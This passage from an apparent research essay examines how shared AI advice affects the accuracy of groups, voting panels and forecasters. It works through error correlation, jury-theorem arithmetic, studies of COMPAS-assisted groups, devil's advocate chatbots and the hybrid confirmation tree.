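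Showing the AI's certainty may be a simpler remedy. People who saw it gave less weight to wrong advice, but also slightly less to right advice, and their individual accuracy hardly changed. The 2025 appendix concludes that communicating certainty brings no meaningful improvement, which is fair for individuals. But in the first table, groups of ten who saw the certainty do about 3 points better than groups of ten who saw only the recommendation, and as well as groups of ten without advice. Groups of five do best when they see the certainty. Showing it therefore seems to remove the group's loss, a benefit that would not have appeared in a test of individuals alone.

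Another option is to divide the work between the AI and people. Fügener and colleagues calculated how best to allocate 100 human judgments across the 100 photographs. In the best plan, the AI alone classified the 64 photographs it was most certain about, one advised person classified each of the next 16, and four or five unadvised people voted on each of the remaining 20. This plan was 19.5 percentage points more accurate than assigning one unadvised person to each photograph, which implies an accuracy of about 88%. Assigning one advised person to each photograph would also take 100 human judgments, but would reach about 80%.

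The plan assigns independent people to the cases where the AI is least reliable and their unique knowledge is most useful. But the researchers tested it on the same photographs and participants they had used to design it, so 88% may be somewhat too high. The plan would also be hard to use in an institution where a person has to look at every case, because it leaves nearly two thirds of cases to the AI.

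Personalisation could also change what the advice says. In *Effective but untrustworthy* (2025), Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa asked 512 people in Japan to judge whether more than half of a simulated image of cells was dark. Most participants tended to overestimate the dark area. On the difficult images, people were right 76% of the time when advised by an accurate AI, 74% when the AI moderately underestimated the dark area, and 62% when it moderately overestimated the area, as most participants tended to do.

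Advice that leans against a person's bias can therefore work almost as well as accurate advice, but making the AI biased on purpose brought no gain here. Participants also tended to trust an AI more when it shared their bias, so letting people choose their own adviser might make their judgments worse. Shirasuna and colleagues measured only individuals. Opposing advice might also improve the vote of a group whose members all err in the same direction, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

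### How far the result carries

The simulated groups are useful evidence because every vote came from a real person who saw real advice. If an institution collects votes separately and its members never talk, combining independent answers afterwards closely matches what the institution does. The main difference is that the participants didn't know they would be part of a group, and people may take less care when others are voting too.

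The size of the loss is less certain. The standard errors in the appendix are only about 0.05 points because the researchers repeated the simulation 10,000 times. Repetition removes the chance variation from drawing groups, but not the uncertainty from having only a few hundred participants and 100 photographs. In the 2019 working paper, unaided people's scores had a standard deviation of 13 points. With a similar spread, the average score of 146 people would have a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of people alone. The choice of photographs is a bigger concern, because all the evidence about unique human knowledge comes from the 23 that the AI got wrong. A three-point gap between groups of ten could easily be larger or smaller with other photographs.

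The simulations also don't apply directly to panels that deliberate. A member who recognises the dog could explain why the AI is wrong and win the others over, which a vote doesn't allow. But a majority who followed the AI might instead talk her out of the right answer. Natali and colleagues (2026) found that groups still improved when AI systems joined them as additional, average-performing teammates, but that deliberation with peers raised human performance most. This gives some reason to hope that discussion protects a group, although an AI that joins as one more member has a different role from one that advises everyone.

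*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that AI makes groups uniform. Players tried to find a hidden word, and each guess was scored by how close it was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess so far. In mixed groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, played about half of the rounds. The best score in a game averaged 120 for mixed groups, 113 for groups of people and 95 for the AI alone. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap widely (102 to 137 and 96 to 130), but the mixed groups' advantage was statistically significant when Li and colleagues compared the best scores from every round. The guesses in mixed groups were about as varied as those in human groups.

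This result doesn't contradict the voting result, because the game rewards a group for its single best guess. A bad guess does little harm when the score immediately shows that it is bad, whereas a wrong vote counts as much as a right one. The AI also took turns with people and didn't give all of them the same recommendation on the same question. Under those conditions, the guesses seem to have stayed varied. An institution that searches for ideas may be more like the game than the photograph task.

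The age of the AI matters too. Inception v3 could only name a class, while current models can give reasons, and a plausible argument may make a wrong answer harder to resist. A more accurate model would also make fewer mistakes for people to catch. The figures of seven people and three points therefore apply only to this AI and these photographs. An institution would have to measure its own figures by having some members judge a sample of cases without advice.

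## Forecasters who consult the same AI

Groups of forecasters usually publish an average or a median instead of taking a vote. When they publish an average, we can calculate how much weight each member should give to an AI they all consult. The weight that is best for each member's own forecast is too high for the group's average.

### The best weight for one person and for ten

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Their errors are zero on average, have variance S, and are independent of one another and of the AI's error. The AI's expected squared error is A. If a person's weight of advice is *w*, their final error is (1 − *w*) times their own error plus *w* times the AI's. Since the two are independent,

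person's expected squared error = (1 − *w*)²S + *w*²A

This is smallest when *w* = S/(S + A). The formula for the group's average differs in one place, because averaging reduces the people's part from S to S/*n*:

group's expected squared error = (1 − *w*)²S/*n* + *w*²A

This is smallest at a lower weight, *w* = (S/*n*)/(S/*n* + A). The AI's part is not divided by *n* because all the members share the AI's error, so averaging can't remove it.

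The following table gives the results for ten people with S = 100 and A = 50.

| Weight on the AI | One person's squared error | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no advice) | 100 | 10 |
| 0.167 (best for the group) | 70.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.667 (best for each person) | 33.3 | 23.3 |

If all ten people combine the AI's estimate with their own as accurately as they individually can, each person's squared error falls by two thirds, but the squared error of the group's average more than doubles. The AI's squared error is half a person's, so the AI should count for as much as two people. But in the average of the advised estimates, the AI has two thirds of the weight and each person's own judgment has one thirtieth, so the AI counts for as much as twenty people.

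Forecasters may therefore help the group by giving the AI less weight than would make their own forecasts most accurate. In this example the group gains from any weight below one third and loses from any weight above it.

A more accurate AI can help the group instead of harming it. If A is 5 instead of 50, the best weight for each person is 0.95, and using it cuts the group's error from 10 to about 4.6. A weight of 0.667 would cut it further, to 3.3. In groups of three or more, the individually best weight raises the group's error above its level without advice exactly when A is greater than S/(*n* − 2). For ten people with S = 100, the limit is 12.5, so the AI has to be almost as accurate as the ten of them together to help. For three people the limit is 100, so any AI more accurate than a single member helps.

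Real forecasters read much of the same news, so their errors are correlated. If every pair of forecasters has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is S(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. This is the variance we would get from a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey statistics. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits it to a 1965 work by Leslie Kish and applies it to teams of AI models.

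Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent people, and with a correlation of 0.3 they are equivalent to only 2.7. Replacing *n* with these numbers raises the limit on A from 12.5 to about 31 and 142. An AI with a squared error of 50 would therefore harm the first group and help the second. To predict how a shared AI will affect its forecasts, an institution needs to know how independent its forecasters were without the AI, which it can estimate from their past errors.

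### Correcting the average afterwards

It would be hard to persuade ten forecasters to give the AI less weight than is best for each of them, especially if their employer rewards individual accuracy. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes correcting the average of their forecasts instead. Each forecaster makes a first forecast, sees the AI's and makes a final one. The procedure then moves the average of the final forecasts towards or away from the average of the first ones.

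In the example above, suppose the first forecasts average 120 and the AI forecasts 90. If everyone moves two thirds of the way to the AI's forecast, the final average is 100. The best weight for the group to put on the AI's forecast is one sixth, which gives 115, so the correction should move the average back up by 15 of the 20 units it fell.

People may also use too little of the advice, and the correction then has to move the average further from the first forecasts. Suppose the AI's squared error is 5 and everyone moves only a tenth of the way towards its forecast. The final average is 117, but the best combination is 100.

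The working paper tested the procedure in three laboratory experiments. The corrected average was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the average of the unassisted forecasts and the average of the AI-assisted forecasts, and in many cases more accurate. To use the procedure, an institution would have to collect and keep everyone's first forecasts. Forecasters who know the AI's answer is coming may put less effort into their first forecast, which would leave less independent judgment for the correction to recover.

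The problem of shared information is older than AI advice. When panel members draw on the same facts, the resulting error does not shrink as the panel grows. *Neutral Pivoting (2024)* proposes a related correction for one-off forecasts, where nobody has a record of each member's accuracy. In every setting the paper considers, the corrected forecast has a smaller expected squared error than the simple average.

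### An early experiment with chatbot assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 test of how a shared AI affects individual and group forecasts. The final sample was 991 people recruited online. They answered six questions about the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and what the dollar-rouble exchange rate would be.

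The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models. One had instructions based on the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The other, the "noisy" assistant, had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

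Errors in the next table are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. The lower two rows leave out a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, on which many answers were wildly wrong.

| | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Error based on group medians, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
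| Average individual error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error based on group medians, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the two assistants reduced individual error by 24% and 28%. The noisy assistant also seems to help the group most when the Bitcoin question is included. When that question is excluded, people with the noisy assistant still have 29% less individual error than the control group, but the error of their median forecasts is almost twice the control group's.

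We would expect that last result if everyone consulted the same poor adviser. When the researchers asked the noisy assistant for its own forecasts, they were too high on all six questions, and the forecast for sea arrivals was more than five times the true number. If the assistant pulled many people's forecasts upwards, their errors would have been less likely to cancel out.

But this is weak evidence. The researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, which left five questions. Their confidence intervals are narrow because they resampled people and kept the questions fixed, so the intervals don't reflect how much the result might change with other questions. The paper also refers to median forecasts for the group, but the calculation it describes could be the median of individual errors, which would measure the accuracy of a typical member instead of the group.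 Schoenegger and colleagues are largely agnostic about the effect on groups, although they reject the claim that AI assistance consistently makes group forecasts worse.

The individual gains also need careful interpretation, because everyone in the experiment used a chatbot. The control group's model may have distracted them, in which case the gains over unaided people would be smaller than those measured. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't establish why the assistants helped. Discussing numbers with any capable chatbot may make people think harder, which would explain why even an assistant with bad instructions was useful.

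The experiment is now mainly a historical record of what AI could do for forecasters, because its assistants had no internet access and their training data ended in April 2023. Xu and colleagues describe a later system that matches superforecaster benchmarks by searching for evidence on smaller questions, reconciling the answers and adjusting the final probability. In the calculation above, A has fallen, so advice that is best for each person is now more likely to help the group too.

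When the AI is strong enough, people may add little to its forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and models predicted how well ventures would do. Combining the best person's predictions with the best model's gave worse results than using the best model's alone. Groups of models also did worse than the best model. However, the best model was known only after the results were in. The tournament also combined predictions made separately, so it did not test people working with an AI.

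### Whether several models count as several advisers

If the problem is that forecasters share an AI adviser, each could consult a different model. This helps less the more correlated the models' errors are.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and their forecasts are combined into a published community forecast. Each model gave a probability for every question. The error is that probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a forecast of 0.7 for something that didn't happen has an error of 0.7.

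The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. Some questions had been settled before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the answers. Leaving out 154 questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the average correlation.

With *n* = 3 and *r* = 0.77, the effective number is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of such models grows. All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't measure this shared bias, and averaging the models doesn't remove it.

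Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3, cited from earlier research on human forecasters, and concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise. This comparison is doubtful because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome.

Two people who know nothing about the questions can still have highly correlated errors, because their answers are compared with the same outcomes. Suppose each person tosses their own coin for each question and answers 40% or 60%, and half of the events happen. Their answers are independent, but both errors are negative whenever an event happens and positive whenever it doesn't. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's answers have a variance of 0.01, so the correlation of their errors is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. If they answer 20% or 80% instead, the correlation is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74, the same as for the least correlated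 pair of models.

A low effective number on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that the models share misconceptions. The two coin-tossers who answer 40% or 60% have an effective number of 1.02 even though they share no beliefs. The effective number is still correct as arithmetic. Averaging the three models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, and no amount of averaging can remove the luck in whether an event happens.

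The human range would be a fair comparison if it came from individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions, with errors defined the same way. Spiro used only the community's combined forecast, so the study doesn't provide that range. Human forecasters' errors on these questions might also be highly correlated.

Some evidence suggests that the correlation between people's errors and an AI's depends heavily on the kind of question. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found that people's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-5's on a benchmark of forecasting questions, but only 0.22 on predictions of effect sizes in survey experiments, where the answers were numbers on a continuous scale. The two tasks also differ in other ways. The 0.96 figure calls for caution too, because the people's average squared error was 0.51, about twice what they would have scored by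 answering 50% every time.

One way to remove the artefact is to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. For the coin-tossers it would then be zero. Another is to use questions with several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. The measure would be useless for yes-or-no questions, because two models that were both wrong would always agree. The paper found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between models that were more accurate.

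Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million numerical answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate roughly. When errors were measured in powers of ten, their correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65.

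Part of this correlation arises because all the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. An audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, but the study can't establish whether they did so more than people would.

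We can apply the figure of 0.59 to the earlier example. If ten people each follow a different model, with A = 50 and a weight of 0.667, the group's squared error is about 15, compared with 23.3 if they all follow the same model and 10 if they use no AI. Consulting different models would thus remove a little over half of the harm.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. It used older questions to fit a weight for each model, then tested the weighted combination on 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended. The weighted combination had a squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average of the models. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative, while individual accuracy made almost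 no difference. An institution that wants a second adviser may therefore do better with a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes.

The improvement Douven reports starts from poor accuracy, though. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the simple average and only slightly worse than the weighted combination. The models had to answer from memory, without searching for news, so they were far less accurate than current forecasting systems can be.

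Spiro's models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are even older. They date from 2024, and several generations have followed. If more accurate models continue to share more of their errors, as the multiple-choice results suggest, the correlation between today's models could be higher than 0.77. Measuring it would require new forecasts on questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

### Whether forecasters have picked up the models' errors

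Correlated models can affect a group's forecast only if its members follow them. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023.

The community forecasts did tend to move towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But both could have been moving towards the truth as news came in, so Spiro fitted a regression that allowed for the eventual outcome:

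change in community forecast = constant + *b*₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + *b*₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient *b*₂ resembles a weight of advice for the whole community. Its estimate was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073), so the community moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecast, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. The result therefore can't rule out a small influence, though the interval's upper end, a weight of about 7%, does seem to rule out a large one.

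Even this applies only to the first months of ChatGPT. The second community forecast came soon after 1 February 2023, before GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro existed, so forecasters could not have consulted either. The test can detect influence only if the chatbot they did have made errors similar to those of these models. The community also had little reason to follow a model, since its squared error on the full set of questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. Since the community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, a minority who copied an AI might not have changed it.

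Spiro also compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, the community and the models overestimated probabilities on largely the same topics (a correlation of 0.87 across five topics). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. If so, people's errors would be correlated with the AI's before anyone consulted it, and its advice would add less than the calculation that assumes independent errors implies.

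With only five topics, however, the change between the two periods could be chance. The shared outcomes may also have produced much of the pattern. If many technology questions happen to end in no, both the community and the models will look too optimistic about technology. Spiro lists one figure per topic for the models, and 199 of the 259 questions in this analysis date from before ChatGPT, so the models' figures would mostly reflect the same outcomes as the community's earlier figures. That could make the two look alike before ChatGPT and less alike afterwards, even if neither had learned from the other.

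## Panels that share one AI adviser, and panels that keep judgments separate

Juries and parole boards have to choose one option and can't publish an average, so they vote or talk until they agree. Suppose a panel has three members who are each right in 70% of cases and whose errors are independent. The majority is right if all three members are right (0.7³, or 34.3% of cases) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), so it is right in 78.4% of cases.

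Now suppose all three consult the same AI. It raises each member's accuracy from 70% to 75%, but the members now make the same mistakes on the same cases. Because their votes are always identical, the majority is also right 75% of the time, which is 3.4 percentage points lower than without the AI.

### What the jury theorem assumes

The figure of 78.4% is a small example of the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) states the theorem in its modern form. If a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and panel members err independently and are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. The members do not have to be equally accurate.

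Shared advice breaks the assumption of independence. On particular cases, it can also undermine the assumption that each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong recommendation persuades most people who see it, each member is more likely to be wrong on that case, and a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong than a smaller one.

However, members rarely copy an AI every time. Suppose they all copy it in some share of cases and vote independently in the rest, and each member is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case. Three independent votes at 75% would produce a correct majority in 84.4% of cases, so the panel still gains from the advice unless its members copy the AI in more than 64% of cases. For a panel of eleven the limit is only 20%, because eleven independent members at 70% reach 92.2% without the AI.

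Copying also makes a unanimous vote less informative. Three independent members who are each right 70% of the time agree in 37% of cases, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so a court could sensibly send split cases for a second look. Three members who always copy the AI never split, and their unanimous verdicts are right 75% of the time.

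### Groups that discuss a case with an AI

Members of a real panel usually talk before they decide, which could expose the AI's mistakes or spread them. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with small groups who had the same AI. Online participants read short profiles of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned the right answers. Then 93 people judged six cases alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed six cases in a chat room until they agreed.

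| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool. If it had been right about 90% of them and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate than individuals. Discussion seems to have made the accuracy of decisions depend more on the accuracy of the AI.

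Pooling three opinions explains little of the extra reliance on wrong advice. If three individuals who each follow wrong advice 53% of the time voted independently, the majority would follow it about 54% of the time, well short of 68%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all the wrong recommendations are equally tempting. Other possible reasons appear in the chat logs. Many groups opened their discussion with the AI's recommendation, and some used it to settle disputes. One participant asked, "Should we go with the machine?" Nearly half of the groups had only two members, so they had no third person to break a tie.

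Groups were not significantly more confident than individuals overall, but they were more confident when they correctly rejected a wrong recommendation (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was under 2 points. The other six measures of fairness showed no significant difference between groups and individuals.

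The experiment had no groups without an AI, so it cannot show whether COMPAS made groups better or worse. The comparison with individuals was not fully randomised, because 22 of the 93 individuals had originally belonged to groups that failed to form. Chiang and colleagues found that groups relied less on the AI when their members differed more in how they weighed race and the seriousness of the charge. Those groups were no more accurate, so making a panel more sceptical of its AI is not enough to improve its decisions.

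### An AI that argues against the recommendation

An old remedy for hasty agreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), such arguments lack authenticity, and the advocate may lose the group's acceptance. A chatbot can take the role without risking its social standing.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this idea with 120 groups. Each member first judged a defendant alone. The group then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided it by majority vote. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In the cases the groups judged, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants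 and 62.5% of the others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a chatbot played that role in one of four versions, all running on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. The chatbot challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

Only the version that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269). This could be a chance result, because it was one of four versions tested and the interval almost touches zero. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data. A devil's advocate is supposed to reduce reliance on wrong recommendations, but none of the versions did so significantly.

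Members of these more accurate groups rated their own performance lower than members in any other condition did, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than members of groups without a chatbot did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. An institution that chose among these designs by asking its staff how well the meetings went might have rejected the only one with any evidence of better decisions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, which studies an AI devil's advocate in groups whose members have unequal power, has the same problem. It measures how safe people feel, whether they voice their opinions and how satisfied they are, but a panel could improve on all three without making better decisions.

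In another design, two AIs argue opposite sides and people judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Individual judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer and judges could question it, the judges' accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Hearing both sides may therefore protect people from a persuasive but wrong adviser.

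The study also put judges into panels. Weighted voting was the most accurate method for human panels, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges reached only 57.6%, but they also started from a lower level. When panels of similar judges deliberated, minorities that began with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities that began with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. The study used both people and language models as judges, so human panels might not behave in quite this way.

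### Advice from several AIs

A panel could also replace its one AI adviser with several. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how individuals, rather than groups, respond to such advice. The 348 participants in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AIs. Every AI was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases and gave a short explanation.

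Three AIs led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. For income, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. For dating, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five AIs brought no further benefit, and the number of AIs had no significant effect on reoffending predictions. If three independent advisers were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right in 78.4% of cases. These AIs were not independent, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases, and models with common origins tend to share errors.

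People's responses depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed with each other. The next table gives the percentage who switched to the AI majority's answer, among participants who saw five AIs and at first disagreed with that majority.

| How the AIs divided | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI made people much less likely to switch their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks. The drop on the income task was smaller and could be due to chance. Dissent is especially useful when the majority is wrong. People who had been right about someone's income kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs disagreed with them, but 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them. However, when five AIs split three to two, advice did not raise accuracy on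 any task.

People may read too much into disagreement among advisers. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, even though at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of them. Unanimity can also mislead, because agreement among five AIs looks the same whether they are all right or all making the same mistake.

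If all the members of a human panel saw answers from the same five AIs, a unanimous error would probably lead more of them to the same wrong answer than an error by a single AI would. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this, but it follows from the high rates of switching when the AIs agree. An institution that buys several AIs to protect its panel should at least show members any dissenting answers along with the majority's.

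### The hybrid confirmation tree

All these designs show people the AI's answer before they finish deciding. In the hybrid confirmation tree, by contrast, the first person and the AI judge the case separately. Only if they disagree does a second person decide, without seeing either answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for its accuracy when all errors are independent and the case has two possible answers. Let *h* be each person's accuracy and *a* the AI's:

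accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person sides with the AI. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the terms are 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%, which add up to 82.6%. The first person and the AI disagree in 14% + 24% = 38% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.38 human judgments per case.

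The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. A panel of three people who are each right 70% of the time gets 78.4% of cases right and needs up to three human judgments per case.

It also follows that the tree overrules the AI only when both people independently reject its answer. The tree therefore beats the AI alone only if two people who agree are right more often than the AI:

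*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 84.5%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the tree scores 86.8%, so letting the AI decide alone, where the law allows it, would be more accurate.

### The tree against ordinary advice

To compare the tree with ordinary AI advice, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged without AI and used their answers to calculate the decision the tree would have produced for each pair. They then compared these results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

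| Dataset | Tree's advantage over advice, in points | 95% interval | Human judgments per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 1.49 |
| Rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer (24 cases) | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer (196 cases) | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 1.33 |
| News headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 1.48 |
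| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 1.20 |
| Mood of book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Mood of beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 1.30 |

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points when pooled (interval 3.73 to 5.27), although the intervals for four individual datasets include zero. Explanations narrowed the gap only in some cases. In four of the datasets, the AI also explained its answers, in 16 different ways. The tree was more accurate in 11 of those comparisons and less accurate in three.

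All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person was little better than a coin toss. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, while the formula gives the tree about 70% if errors are independent. The tree had its largest advantage over plain advice on this dataset, but an institution should have used the AI alone instead of either.

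The tree also brings in a second person for a fifth to a half of all cases, while the advised person works alone. Some of the 4.45 points may therefore come from the extra person rather than from keeping judgments separate. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to give advised people a second opinion on the same number of cases.

### Why people gain so little from good advice

The two methods differ only when the first person and the AI disagree. On average across the datasets, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13. The next table applies the average rates that Berger and colleagues found for each method.

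| Who was right at first | Cases per 100 | Correct with advice | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| The person | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 17 or 18 | 21 |

When the AI's advice was right but contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who judged the case afresh reached the AI's answer 71% of the time. People who saw the advice rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, largely because they rejected most advice, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. Ordinary advice was therefore better for an institution that mainly wants people to catch the AI's mistakes, but the tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

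Berger and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. The hit rate is the share of right but contradicting advice that people adopt, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they adopt. A function *z* converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

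discrimination *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

bias *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

A *d′* of zero means that people can't tell right advice from wrong at all, and a positive *c* means that they are reluctant to take any advice. The average rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and were also reluctant to take advice.

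The earlier example, with people at 70% and the AI at 80%, shows how much each problem lowers accuracy. With these rates, advised people would be right 75.4% of the time. If they became neither reluctant nor eager to take advice, but got no better at telling right advice from wrong, they would be right 78.2% of the time. Changing only their willingness to take advice could raise this to at most 80.4%, when they would adopt 93% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong. Training staff to trust the AI more would therefore recover most of the lost accuracy, but staff would then be doing little more than copying the AI.

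The tree's 82.6% in this example is probably too high as well, because it assumes independent errors. In the data, the second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. If we use those rates and keep the example's disagreements, the tree's accuracy drops to 79.6%, slightly below the AI alone. In some of the ten datasets, the tree was also less accurate than the AI alone, although it came closer than ordinary advice did.

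### Using the tree in an institution

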